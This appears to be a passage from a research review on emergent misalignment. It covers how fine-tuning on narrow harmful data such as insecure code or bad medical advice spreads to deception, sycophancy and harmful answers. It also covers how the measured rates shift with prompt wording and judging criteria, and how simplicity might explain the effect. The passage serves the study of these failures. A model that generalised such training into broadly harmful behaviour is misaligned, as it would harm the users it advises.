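The 20% figure for insecure code comes from eight questions the researchers selected. On questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, close to that of a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Critics also point out that the later datasets require less generalization. Bad medical advice has much more in common with bad relationship advice than insecure code does, since both are advice in plain English. Defenders of the broad reading reply that they define a domain by its subject, and that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to encouraging murder is a large step. By the critics' definition, the topics that Mukherjee and colleagues tested are all closely related.

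Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, propose a stricter definition. Both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be merely a loss of ability. For instance, it doesn't count if a model trained on insecure code writes malware on request. They fine-tuned eight models using 13 datasets, then tested them on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased, so the overall rate is not enough to identify the rule a model has learned.

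Measured rates also depend on the wording of the test. Studies disagree about whether mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set prevents the effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that much of this disagreement came from the length of the evaluation prompts. Lengthening the standard short questions substantially changed the measured rate. *ContextLift* (2026) reports that mixing in general safety data reduced misaligned answers from over a third to between 1.9% and 5.6%. Adding one sentence to the test prompt that hinted at the training topic raised the rate again, to 18.9% for models trained on security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

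The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the judge's criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues scored about 547,000 answers with both their own criteria and those of Betley and colleagues, and classed 25.4% as unsafe under their own but only 4.3% under the older ones. Training the first layers gave a higher slope than training the last layers under both sets of criteria, so the comparison between layers is more reliable than any particular rate.

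### Simplicity as an explanation or a new name

A rule's length in English doesn't determine how simple it is for a model. The broad rule "be harmful" is shorter than "be harmful when the question is about medicine", but if a model already separates medical questions from others, the extra condition may add almost no complexity. As with availability, simplicity explains the results only if someone can measure it before seeing how the model generalises.

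Soligo and colleagues partly provide such a measure by directly comparing the stability of a broad and a narrow solution. They also reported that models trained on different harmful datasets share a common internal direction for misalignment, which would make the broad rule a single, reusable change. Li and colleagues found that this holds only for similar datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were closely aligned (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

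Stability is related to flatness, which is how far the weights can move before the loss rises. A flat solution has a shorter description because its weights can be specified less precisely. However, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that many measures of flatness are unreliable. For example, doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving them in the next leaves the function unchanged but can alter its measured flatness. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses a measure that stays the same under any smooth reparameterization of the weights, but the paper does not apply this measure to emergent misalignment.

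Reddy and colleagues compared how training on different examples would change a model's weights. In models already trained on insecure code, they calculated the gradient for each insecure example and for the harmful answers the model gave to unrelated questions. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that makes the insecure code more likely also makes the harmful answers more likely. A randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests how the behaviour could spread, but because the models were already misaligned, it cannot show that the similarity caused the spread.

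The prequential method used for coloured digits could test more directly whether simplicity explains these results. A researcher would make one dataset with harmful answers on every topic and another with harmful answers only on medicine, then measure how many bits a fresh copy of the model needs to learn each. If simplicity is the explanation, the broad rule should need fewer bits, and the difference should predict how far harmful answers spread to other topics when the training data contain only medical questions. The difference should also shrink or reverse when only the last three layers are trained, and hardly change with the rank of a LoRA update. For sycophancy, the broad rule should need fewer bits whichever layers are trained. If the measure failed these predictions, calling the learned rule "simple" would not explain why the model learned it.
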